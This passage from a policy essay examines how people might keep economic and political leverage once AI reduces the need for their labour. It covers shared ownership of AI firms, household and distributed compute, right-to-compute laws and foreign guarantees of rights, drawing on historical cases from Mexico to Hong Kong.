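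Guatemala's elected government took unused land from large estates, including those of the American-owned United Fruit Company. Some families received full title, and others received the right to use the land for life. In 1954, exiles backed by the Central Intelligence Agency invaded, the army refused to defend the president, and the new government cancelled the reform. Stronger titles would probably not have saved the families' farms, because the old owners still had their money and a powerful foreign ally.

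No government took back the Russian or Czech shares in this way. Russians could exchange their vouchers for shares in state companies or sell them immediately, and many sold them for a few dollars. Others gave theirs to investment funds that later disappeared. Managers bought shares from their own workers, whose wages and jobs they controlled. But the largest fortunes came from a separate deal in 1995, when the government borrowed from banks, pledged shares in its best companies as security and did not repay. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank gained 78% of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million.

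Czechs paid about a week's wages for a book of points, which they could bid for shares. In the first round, they entrusted about 70% of the points to investment funds, and one group of funds promised a tenfold return. The fund managers controlled companies in which they had invested little of their own money. Some sold a company's assets cheaply to firms they owned, a practice Czechs called tunnelling. The country had no independent securities regulator until 1998. Many citizens kept legal title to their shares and the right to sell them, but lost the shares' value because they had given up control.

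Czechs kept free elections and a generous welfare state after losing the shares, so broad share ownership is not necessary for either. But Czech employers and governments still needed Czech workers.

### Why governments give land without full rights

Many governments have given people land while withholding the right to sell it, rent it out or borrow against it. The political scientist Michael Albertus explains why in *Property without Rights* (2021). A ruler who breaks up large estates weakens rival landowners and wins support in the countryside. But farmers with full rights could borrow from a bank and would no longer need the ruler's help. If the ruler withholds some of those rights, farmers have to rely on the state for loans, seed and fertiliser, and officials can favour those who vote for the ruler.

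Mexico is his best-known example. After its revolution, the government gave about half of the country's land to rural communities called *ejidos*. Members could farm their plots but could not legally sell, rent or mortgage them until 1992, and could lose a plot they left idle for two years. Albertus and three colleagues found that the government distributed more land in election years and where the risk of rural unrest was greater. Support for the ruling party, which held the presidency until 2000, declined more slowly in states with more land reform.

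Albertus finds that governments tend to complete these rights when farmers gain political influence under democracy, or when foreign lenders insist on it. People who had lost their leverage could not count on either. A government that paid everyone an income from AI, but kept legal ownership of the AI and set the amount, would have much the same hold over them as Mexico's ruling party had over its farmers. It could keep that hold as long as it did not need to borrow from abroad.

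### What Alaska protected and what it left open

Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund but not the yearly dividend paid to residents. Voters created the fund in 1976 through a constitutional amendment, and it receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. The state can invest the principal but not spend it. The amendment sent the fund's income to the state's general account unless a law provided otherwise, according to Midpage's summary of *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). Legislators then created the dividend by ordinary law, with a formula for calculating it.

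In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. According to the Anchorage Daily News (2017), Wielechowski argued that the dividend law required the state to pay dividends automatically, so there was no yearly appropriation for a governor to veto.

The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. The state constitution forbids legislators to reserve revenue for a particular purpose, and the court held that the 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund but not the income coming out. The court said that without another amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs", as quoted in the Peninsula Clarion's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker’s veto of PFD funds*. According to a legal memo for the Alaska Legislature, lawmakers may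 take any amount from the fund's earnings each year and divide it as they like.

The dividend has been unpredictable since. It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the U.S. Senate bill *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which cites Alaska as a model. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 payment was one of the lowest in 20 years, although the fund was worth $83 billion. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, and prices have more than tripled since.

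The 2026 budget shows how much the dividend depends on bargaining. The governor asked for $2.37 billion, or about $3,500 per person. The House approved enough for about $1,500, and the final budget included $674 million, enough for $1,000, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026). Residents received $1,200 because the state added a $200 energy payment, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The same budget moved $1.49 billion into the fund's principal to protect it from inflation, more than twice the amount for the $1,000 dividend.

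The principal, which the constitution protects, did better than the dividend, though the constitutional text may not be the only reason. The constitution does not require legislators to protect the principal from inflation, but they have a strong interest in doing so because the state now pays for much of its ordinary spending from the fund's earnings. Almost every voter receives the dividend. Voters also want schools and roads, and Alaska has no state income tax to pay for them, so much of the money they lost in dividends came back to them as public services.

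Alaskans have received a dividend every year since 1982, a respectable record for an ordinary law. But throughout that period they could vote, and the state needed their work. If legislators can cut the dividend this far while people have that leverage, it would be unreliable once they lost that leverage.

### Who would own AI under the current proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious bill in June 2026. Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would have to issue new shares to the federal government until it owned half of the company. Whenever they issued more shares, they would have to give the government enough to keep its half from being diluted. The government would receive the same proportion of each class of shares, so founders could not outvote it by holding special shares with extra votes.

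| Proposal | Who holds title | Who votes the shares | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | A trust fund in the US Treasury | Seven commissioners appointed by the president | Congress, which must also approve each year's payments |
| Government stake in OpenAI | The government | Whoever the agreement names | The government, by selling |
| Universal capital accounts | The account holder | Usually a fund manager | Congress could stop new deposits more easily than take existing savings |
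| Income paid from taxes on AI companies | Existing shareholders | Existing shareholders | Congress, by repealing the tax or the payment |

Under the Sanders bill, the president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove similarly protected members of several agencies while their lawsuits continued. With half of the votes, the commissioners could block a decision but would need other shareholders' support to pass one.

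The payments repeat Alaska's mistake. The U.S. Senate bill says only that 5% of the fund's value is "authorized to be appropriated" each year, so Congress could pay less or nothing. Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that 5% would give each American more than $1,000 a year.

That sum would be hard to raise, because the fund may not make payments that require it to sell shares. The money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders accepts that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Paying out 5% of the fund's $7 trillion would take $350 billion a year. The companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, since other shareholders would receive as much as the public. Large American companies currently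 pay dividends of a little over 1% of their market value. At 1.2%, the fund would receive $84 billion, or about $250 per person.

The American Action Forum, a policy group, objects that the government would have a representative in every AI boardroom. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competing companies, but its representatives would all have the same goals, so they might vote alike without any agreement. A president who controlled the commission could also influence every leading AI company at once, which is the more serious worry in terms of leverage.

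Industry proposals are less detailed. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, among other ideas that the company calls "early and exploratory". OpenAI has also reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake in the company. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that this would raise a conflict of interest. A government that earned money from OpenAI would lose some of it by regulating the company strictly. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want a public stake as a kind of insurance against regulation.

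A stake of this size would also add little to most people's incomes. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, 5% of it would come to about $150 per American, paid once.

Amodei mentions universal capital accounts and a basic income paid for by taxing AI companies or capital gains. One clear advantage of accounts is that each person legally owns their savings. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, whereas Congress can usually cut a benefit without compensation. The United States already has a small account scheme, which deposits $1,000 for each child born between 2025 and 2028 and invests it in index funds. But the fund managers vote the shares, so the children get no control over any company.

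In a July survey, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). President Trump has also spoken of making the public "a partner" in the industry. Even so, Roll Call considers the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

### Whether a need for taxes protects owners

The state's need for taxes might protect people who own AI systems, as Goldstein and Salib expect, or the state might take what they own, as Leicht warns. Which is more likely depends on how well the asset would run without its owners. Suppose a business earns 100 a year and pays 30 of it in tax. If the business relies on its owner's skill, the government might earn only 20 a year after seizing it, and would do better to keep collecting tax. If AI runs the business, the government might earn 80 a year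 after seizing it, 50 more than it collected in tax. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 50 every year is worth 500 today. The government would then leave the owner alone only if a seizure cost it more than 500 in lawsuits, sanctions, unrest and lost investment.

A government's need for revenue therefore protects the business better than it protects the owner. Yukos was one of Russia's largest taxpayers in 2003, when the government arrested Khodorkovsky and began billing the company enormous sums for back taxes. State-owned Rosneft acquired most of its oilfields, and the wells kept producing. In 2014, an international tribunal ordered Russia to pay the former majority shareholders $50 billion, but Russia has refused.

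Owners of AI would have one advantage over owners of oil wells. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a government that seized a data centre would soon need somebody to pay for the next one, and investors frightened by the seizure might refuse. But only those who can finance a data centre would have this leverage, and it would fade if the government could pay for new chips with profits from the data centres it had already seized.

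Spreading the shares among 100 million voters would make seizing them much riskier for an elected government, but not for one that had stopped holding fair elections. Carvalho thinks it unlikely that elites will stop needing labour and undo the reforms of the twentieth century, but catastrophic if they do. People would most need their shares to protect them in that situation.

### Bans on sale

People can lose their shares without fraud or force. Suppose a share pays 10 a year. A family behind on its rent needs money now, so it discounts the future by 30% a year and values the share at about 33. A rich investor who discounts by 5% values the same share at 200. Both are happy to trade at 50, and after enough trades like this, rich investors own nearly everything.

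Taiwan's land reform suggests that a temporary ban on sale can help keep ownership broad. Tenants could not sell their new land until they had paid for it, which usually took ten years, and most of them kept it. The government paid the landlords partly in shares of four state companies, which they were free to sell. Many small landlords sold their shares below face value, and a few rich families gained control of the largest company, Taiwan Cement. The ban may not fully explain the difference, because the tenants farmed their land for a living and few landlords knew anything about cement.

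However, a ban on sales gives power to whoever administers it. From 1887, the United States divided many Native American reservations into individual plots, which it held in trust for 25 years so the owners could not sell them. A 1906 law let officials end the trust early for owners they judged "competent". Those owners then had to pay property tax and could sell or lose the land. By 1934, Native owners had lost about 27 million acres of these plots. Where the trust continued, the government leased out land and collected rent for the owners. It kept such poor records that in 2009 it agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement.

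A later law left more of the decision to the owners. In 1971, Congress settled Native land claims in Alaska by giving 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new corporations, whose shares went to about 80,000 Alaska Natives. They could not sell the shares for 20 years. Before the 20 years ended, Congress extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. More than fifty years after the settlement, the regional corporations are still Native-owned, and shareholders elect their directors.

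The Alaska Native model has drawbacks. Shareholders cannot sell their shares to pay for an operation or a house. People born after the 1971 law got shares only if they inherited them, received them as a gift or belonged to a corporation that voted to include them. Congress could also change the rules again.

Even so, it would be a better model for AI than a fund run by presidential appointees. Each adult could hold one voting share, which they could not sell unless the shareholders voted to allow sales. Most people would not have time to study company accounts, so they would delegate their votes, as Czechs did with their points. The law would have to let them replace a delegate at any time, and bar delegates from doing business with the companies they oversaw. The shareholders could then dismiss a board that helped the government repress them, though they would still need the people running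 the data centres to obey the new board.

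## Spreading control of computing power

Unlike a shareholder in an AI company, someone with an AI chip at home can switch it off without asking anybody. Proposals to spread compute are meant to give people this kind of control, but they cover several arrangements that would give people very different amounts of power.

| Arrangement | What each person gets | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
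| Income claim | A share of the money that chips earn | Whoever makes the payments |
| Usage allowance | A set amount of AI use | The company that runs the data centre |
| Private chips | A machine at home | Anyone who can seize it, disable it or cut its power |
| Regional or cooperative data centre | A vote on what the site does | Its managers, the power company or a government that occupies it |
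| Shared control | A say over certain uses, which need several parties' consent | Whoever can run the system without those parties |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a "universal basic compute" allowance. Everybody would get a share of a future model's computing power and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. The commentator Weeks reports that in 2026 Altman spoke instead of "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities". A family without wages could sell its allowance to buy groceries, but the company would still run the chips and could suspend the family's account.

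A cooperative data centre would give its members more control. The United States already has roughly 900 electric cooperatives, whose customers elect the board.

### Who has the chips now

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of the Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total at 17.1 million. An equal share for each person on Earth would be about three minutes of one H100 a day.

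Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* adds that 72% of the compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Even leading AI developers own few of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million, but both rented nearly all of them from cloud companies.

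### What people can run themselves

Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. By Epoch AI's overall measure, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Public tests may make the gap look too small. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, compared with four to six on public ones.

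Few people could run the best open models at home. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. Even at half a byte each, the parameters would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory. The RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes, so a household would need 44 cards to hold the model.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the practical lag might be longer, because developers often tune small models for particular tests. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that a model running on one RTX 5090 will match today's largest open models in about 18 months.

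A lag of a few months matters more as progress speeds up. If AI improves twice as fast, a model nine months out of date is as far behind as one 18 months out of date used to be.

### Why running a model is easier to spread than training one

Running a model is called inference. A million people can each run a copy of the same model on separate machines, and no machine has to wait for the others. In training, many chips process different data and have to keep combining their results.

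Home internet connections are far too slow to do this in the ordinary way. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 671 billion parameters and a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange of updates would take about eight days, and training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so training would take about 5,000 years.

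Engineers have made distributed training practical by having computers exchange updates less often and compressing those updates heavily. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Each participant took 30 training steps alone, then sent an update compressed more than 146-fold. The model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out in 2023. But each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are powerful data-centre chips, and only about 20 took part at a time, according to Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*.

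Other projects split the model itself, so that each machine holds only a part. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model called Pluralis-8B this way in 40 days. Their 330 machines were mostly consumer hardware and kept joining and leaving, yet the run was 63% as efficient as a data centre. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes training a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 separate chips, about 65% as fast as in one place. However, the chips were in five professional data centres, and the developers stopped after two days because of the cost.

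When Epoch AI reviewed the field in December 2025, the largest distributed training runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, a pace that would let them catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. If they don't catch up, households would have to rely on others to train the models they run.

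People at home can still help with part of the training. In Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, home computers generate a model's practice answers while one data-centre chip trains the model on them and sends back a new version about every ten minutes.

### What an owner needs besides a chip

A chip gives its owner little power if somebody else controls the things it depends on. The most obvious of these is electricity, which a government can cut off street by street. Solar panels and a battery would help, though they cost more than many gaming graphics cards.

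A downloaded model works without the internet, but its owner would need a network to sell computing time or coordinate with other owners. Iran's government cut off nearly all internet access for about a week during the protests of November 2019.

The owner also needs software and up-to-date models. An old model keeps working after its developer stops publishing new ones, but it would be a poor defence against a government with much newer AI.

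Replacement chips may be the hardest to secure. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that chip production now limits how quickly anyone can add compute, and that new factories take years to build. Households would bid against Microsoft for the same chips.

Finally, nobody else should be able to switch the machine off. In 2022, Russian troops stole tractors and combine harvesters from a John Deere dealer in Ukraine and shipped them to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked them remotely. A government could use the same feature against a lawful owner. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches, but a future law could require them, or require chips to stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence.

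### A million homes and one data centre

If a million American households each had one H100-equivalent, their combined computing power would be slightly less than that estimated for SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.16 million H100-equivalents.

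OpenAI's computing fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts for its 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. The table applies that rate to both cases, though actual power use would vary by machine.

| | A million homes | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1 million | About 1.16 million |
| Power | 1.1 gigawatts | 1.3 gigawatts |
| H100-equivalents at each site | 1 | About 1.16 million |
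| Connection between chips | Home internet | Purpose-built network |

The homes would have about 86% of the data centre's computing power, and could do almost as much work as the data centre if the work splits into small, separate jobs. But no home could run Kimi K3 alone, since the model would need 18 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Each household's electricity use would nearly double if its chip ran all day. Data-centre chips would also cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A million RTX 5090s would cost less than $2.5 billion at the 2025 price, but each has only about two fifths of an H100's peak speed by Nvidia's specifications, so the homes would have a little over a third of Colossus 2's computing power.

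The households' share of the world's compute would also shrink quickly. A million H100-equivalents is about 6% of Stanford's total of 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grew at that rate and the households bought nothing more, their share would fall below 1% within two years. A single handout of chips would therefore protect people much less than a programme that kept replacing them.

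### Whether a ruler could take a million machines

A ruler could occupy ten data centres in a morning, but a thousand police teams each visiting 20 homes a day would need 50 days to collect a million machines. Owners would have time to warn each other and hide their chips, and some officers might refuse to take part. At the same rate, however, 100,000 police robots could finish in half a day. A million sites are hard to seize mainly because the job takes so much human work, and automation would remove that obstacle.

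Finding the machines might not be difficult either. Sellers keep records, and a chip that doubles a home's electricity use would show up on the meter. Many owners would also obey an order to hand in their machines, especially if they were paid. Australians handed in about 650,000 guns during the buyback of 1996 and 1997.

People sometimes keep forbidden hardware for decades. Iran banned satellite dishes in the 1990s, and its police have destroyed huge numbers, yet in 2016 the culture minister said that about 70% of Iranians broke the ban. Epoch AI estimates that, despite American export controls, smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. But selling chips to buyers outside American jurisdiction is much safer than hiding one from the local police.

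A ruler who only wanted more compute would have little reason to raid homes, because a captured data centre can keep running, while a million assorted home machines would need a new building, power supply and network. The danger is greater if owners use their machines against the government. Without seizing the chips, the government could then cut off the network, ban the sale of replacements and wait for the chips to become obsolete.

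Owners would have very little leverage if they switched off their machines in protest. Even if the ruler had been using all 17.1 million H100-equivalents in the world, losing a million would remove less than 6% of them. In the leverage formula, *c* would be small and *r* high, because data centres could take over the work. Private chips would still give people some independence by helping them run a business, check official claims or prepare a court case without a company's permission.

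### Leicht's objection and the best reply

Leicht points out that, on the thin veneer view, a state could simply take compute from people who had no other leverage. The best reply is that owners could use compute to defend themselves, which they could not do with a share certificate. A million AI systems could look for signs of a planned seizure, spread warnings, keep a private network running and record abuses for foreign courts. This might make seizure harder even if nobody needed the owners' labour.

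This would work only if the owners' AI could compete with the ruler's, which would probably be newer and have far more compute. Leicht's objection therefore seems right about isolated households, but it is less convincing about regional data centres whose owners have another source of power. American states, for example, have their own police, courts and tax revenue. If each of the 50 states controlled a large data centre, a president would have to defeat or win over 50 governments to seize them all. Those governments might also stop needing their citizens, but they would still have reason to guard their compute against Washington.

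### Systems that need several parties' consent

Splitting a model between several parties could give each of them a veto. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way for participants to train and run a model together without anyone ever assembling the complete weights. Avraham and colleagues divided Pluralis-8B into seven consecutive stages, each copied across many machines, and no participant held the full weights. If everyone holding a particular stage withdrew, the model would stop.

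Suppose a government relied on such a model to run its police, and the constitution gave the courts control of one stage, the states another and an elected citizens' body a third. Each could halt the model by switching off its own machines. The veto would be crude, because the people holding a middle stage would see only streams of numbers and could not easily tell a murder investigation from a purge. They would need a separate way to inspect requests before they reached the model.

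Somebody also has to decide who may join. In Avraham and colleagues' system, a single service called the Authorizer admits new machines and assigns them to stages. Whoever controlled a service like that could fill a stage with loyal participants. The government could also abandon the shared model for one of its own, so the veto would be valuable only while the government had no good substitute.

### The security costs

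Widely distributed compute would also help criminals and terrorists. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for such misuse and block the customer, but nobody can do that when the customer runs the model at home.

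Home machines are often badly protected as well. In 2016, criminals used malware called Mirai to hijack hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, then knocked major websites offline with them. A million hijacked AI chips could do much more harm.

Distribution could also make dangerous training harder to stop. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for regulating AI assume that developers train frontier models in a few large data centres, which governments can find. If chips were spread out so that a dictator could not find them, safety inspectors would have the same difficulty.

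One compromise is to let people own small numbers of chips privately but require owners of large clusters to register them. Slow home connections would limit what anyone could train in secret, and inspectors could concentrate on the biggest sites. People could still misuse any open model that fits on their machines. A regional data centre could do more to prevent that by checking for misuse under rules its members had chosen, though a ruler could find it more easily than chips in people's homes.

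### Right-to-compute laws

Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, lets state and local governments restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A court applying that test would probably reject a general ban on home AI chips.

New Hampshire has considered both a constitutional right and an ordinary law. The constitutional amendment, CACR 6, would have declared that individuals' right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed". LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2025) records that the state House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026. The ordinary bill, HB 1124, passed the House in March after a House committee backed it 15 to 0. But after a Senate vote in May it went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124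 (2026)* (2026).

New Hampshire's *HB 1124* (2026) used nearly the same test as Montana's act. Its definition of computing resources covered almost any hardware, software, network or service that handles information. The bill listed several acceptable reasons for restrictions, such as preventing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres, and allowed others. It also left federal law unchanged, so it would not have stopped the federal government from seizing chips or requiring kill switches.

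Laws like these protect both citizens and large firms, but firms gain more. The New Hampshire bill set no limit on size, so it would have protected a student's gaming card and a company's data centre equally. A company would have had the lawyers to use it to challenge a town's ban on data centres. The bill did not give anyone chips, and it restrained only governments, so a manufacturer could still have disabled a customer's machine.

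A law meant mainly for citizens could protect only owners below a certain size and forbid governments and manufacturers from remotely disabling a machine without a court order. It could also stop power companies from disconnecting people for running AI at home. Even then, a state legislature could repeal it by an ordinary vote, and owners would still need to buy new chips every few years.

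## Treaties and foreign guarantors

A foreign state or international body might guarantee a domestic settlement by promising to cut off aid, stop selling the country chips, impose sanctions or send troops if a ruler breaks it. The country's legislature cannot repeal such a threat the way it can repeal its own right-to-compute law.

Most human-rights treaties include no such promise. More than 170 countries, including North Korea since 1981, have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free speech, fair trials and the vote. A committee of experts reviews reports from each government and publishes criticism, but no other state has to act if the government ignores it.

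### What a guarantor needs

A guarantor needs information about breaches, the means to punish them and a lasting interest in doing so. It also needs people inside the country who can call on it for help. The federal government had all of these in the American South in the early 1870s, but Black voters later lost its protection, largely because Northern politicians lost interest.

A ruler has reason to keep a guaranteed promise if

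p × L > G

Here p is the chance that the guarantor acts, L is what the ruler would then lose, and G is what the ruler would gain by breaking the promise. Suppose cancelling elections is worth 10 to a ruler, and sanctions would cost 40. A 30% chance of sanctions means an expected loss of 12, so the elections go ahead. If AI then makes the country half as dependent on foreign trade, the expected loss falls to 6 and the ruler cancels them. To deter the ruler again, the guarantor would have to raise p above 50%, which is hard if sanctions also hurt its own exporters. (These numbers are invented.)

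### Treaties, peace settlements and regional organisations

Treaties without an enforcer sometimes change how governments behave. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons compared governments that ratified the main human-rights treaties with those that did not, and tried to correct for the fact that well-behaved governments are more likely to ratify. The treaties helped mostly in countries that were partly democratic or moving towards democracy, because people in stable democracies needed them less and people in stable dictatorships had no way to use them. Campaigners in these partly democratic countries could cite a treaty in court or organise around it. Colombian lawyers, for example, relied partly on international human-rights law in the case that led the Constitutional Court to legalise some abortions in 2006.

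A 2002 study of 166 countries by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway found that ratification often made no difference and sometimes went with worse behaviour than expected. Simmons's result may partly explain this, since an average over all countries would hide gains in the middle group. But if treaties work by helping people sue, campaign and vote, they will do less for people whose governments no longer need to listen to them.

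Outside guarantees seem to matter more in civil wars. In *Committing to Peace* (2002), the political scientist Barbara Walter studied 72 civil wars between 1940 and 1992. The two sides negotiated in 37 of them, signed a settlement in 23 and carried it out in only 13. To settle, each side had to disarm and trust the other not to attack, which is a commitment problem. Walter found that settlements were much more likely to succeed if an outside power promised to protect both sides while they disarmed. The promise was credible when the outsider had its own interests in the country, enough force to punish a breach and a way to show it would use that force, such as stationing troops there.

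In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Virginia Page Fortna estimated that peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. They tended to go to the harder cases, so the result is unlikely to reflect outsiders choosing to guarantee settlements that would have lasted anyway.

Former fighters are most vulnerable while they disarm, which takes months or years, but citizens who had lost their leverage to machines would need a guarantee indefinitely. Few guarantors keep a large force in place that long. NATO sent about 60,000 troops to Bosnia after the 1995 peace agreement. Foreign troops were still there thirty years later, but they numbered in the low thousands at most.

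Regional organisations can last longer. In *Democracy from Above* (2005), Jon Pevehouse used data from 1950 to 1992 and found that countries in organisations whose members were more democratic on average were more likely to become democratic, and that joining such an organisation helped new democracies survive. In Paraguay in 1996, General Lino Oviedo defied the elected president's order to resign. Brazil and Argentina warned that Paraguay would lose its place in the regional trade bloc if there was a coup, the United States also objected, and Oviedo backed down. However, organisations of democracies prefer to admit countries that already look stable, which probably explains some of the link between membership and democracy.

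### Hong Kong

Hong Kong is the closest historical parallel to promising protections to people who are losing their leverage. In the Joint Declaration of 1984, Britain agreed to hand the colony to China in 1997, and China promised that the city would keep its own laws, courts, economic system and civil liberties for 50 years afterward. The declaration is a binding treaty, but it gave Britain no way to enforce China's promises. A joint committee of diplomats met only until 2000. China does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so Britain could not sue there without China's consent.

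At first China needed Hong Kong's money, port and managers. World Bank figures, in dollars at market exchange rates, show how quickly the mainland outgrew the city:

| Year | Hong Kong's economy as a share of mainland China's | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 13% | Britain and China sign the Joint Declaration |
| 1993 | 27% | The ratio peaks |
| 1997 | 18% | Britain hands over the city |
| 2003 | 10% | Mass protest defeats a national security bill |
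| 2014 | 3% | Mass protest fails to win free elections for the city's leader |
| 2020 | 2% | Beijing imposes a national security law |

Between 1997 and 2020, the ratio halved about every eight years. In 2003, about half a million people marched against the security bill and a pro-business party deserted the government, which then withdrew the bill. Even larger crowds in 2019 forced the city's government to drop a bill allowing extradition to the mainland. But in June 2020, Beijing wrote a security law itself and put it into force without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with up to life in prison. In 2021, Beijing cut the share of legislators whom voters elect directly from half to less than a quarter.

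Hong Kong's ban on colluding with foreign forces undermined the guarantee, because people there can now go to prison for asking a foreign government to impose sanctions. In December 2025, a court convicted the newspaper owner Jimmy Lai, a British citizen, of conspiring to collude.

Britain suspended its extradition treaty with Hong Kong, extended an arms embargo and, in March 2021, declared China in ongoing breach of the Joint Declaration. The United States froze the assets of several officials, including the city's leader, Carrie Lam, who said she had to keep piles of cash at home because no bank would serve her. None of this reversed the law. Britain had become a much weaker guarantor because its economy, almost twice the size of China's in 1984, was less than a fifth the size of China's in 2020.

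Britain's most useful response was to offer visas to Hong Kong residents with British national status and their families, and more than 150,000 people had moved by 2025. Britain could do this without any power over Beijing because it controls its own borders. But visas don't protect the institutions people leave behind, and a country that no longer needed workers might be less willing to offer them.

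The city's falling economic weight does not fully explain the timing. The ratio had fallen below 4% by 2010, a decade before the security law. The 2019 protests gave Beijing a more immediate motive, and the opposition hoped to win a majority in the legislative elections due in September 2020. Xi Jinping had also tightened control across China since 2012, including in places that never had much leverage. The pandemic may have helped too, by keeping crowds off the streets and foreign governments busy.

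Macau, the former Portuguese colony next door, passed its own security law in 2009 with little resistance, and Beijing never imposed one there. This suggests opposition provoked the crackdown in Hong Kong, while the city's declining importance meant Beijing had less to lose from it. Beijing still needed Hong Kong's banks and stock exchange, which channelled foreign money into China. But it could keep them running without the protesters, so the city's remaining economic value gave ordinary residents little leverage.

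### The Åland Islands

The Åland Islands, a Swedish-speaking archipelago in the Baltic, have fared much better. After the First World War, most islanders wanted to leave Finland and join Sweden. In 1921, the League of Nations awarded the islands to Finland, which promised to preserve Swedish-language schools, favour local people in land sales and limit voting in local elections to established residents. The League agreed to monitor whether Finland kept these promises, and the islanders could send complaints to the League.

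The League of Nations dissolved in 1946, but Åland kept its autonomy, and new laws widened it in 1951 and 1991. Finland cannot change the current law without the consent of Åland's parliament. Only about 30,000 people live on the islands, roughly 0.5% of Finland's population, so they could hardly have won these protections by threatening the Finnish economy.

Åland's autonomy has lasted for 80 years without its original guarantor, the League of Nations, so it is good evidence that rights can persist but weaker evidence that foreign guarantees protect them. Finland has been a democracy throughout and gives up little by allowing the autonomy. Sweden is a friendly neighbour with an interest in the islanders, and Swedish speakers on the Finnish mainland have their own party, which often joins governments. The League's guarantee did far less for minorities elsewhere. Poland stopped cooperating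 with the League's supervision in 1934 and faced no serious penalty.

### Frozen funds and Hungary

The European Union had far more to withhold when Viktor Orbán's government was rewriting Hungary's constitution. It can suspend a member's voting rights, but only if all the other members agree that the country has seriously breached the union's values, and Poland's government promised to protect Orbán. A rule adopted in 2020 made money easier to withhold by letting 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population, freeze funds if breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget.

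| Date | Decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
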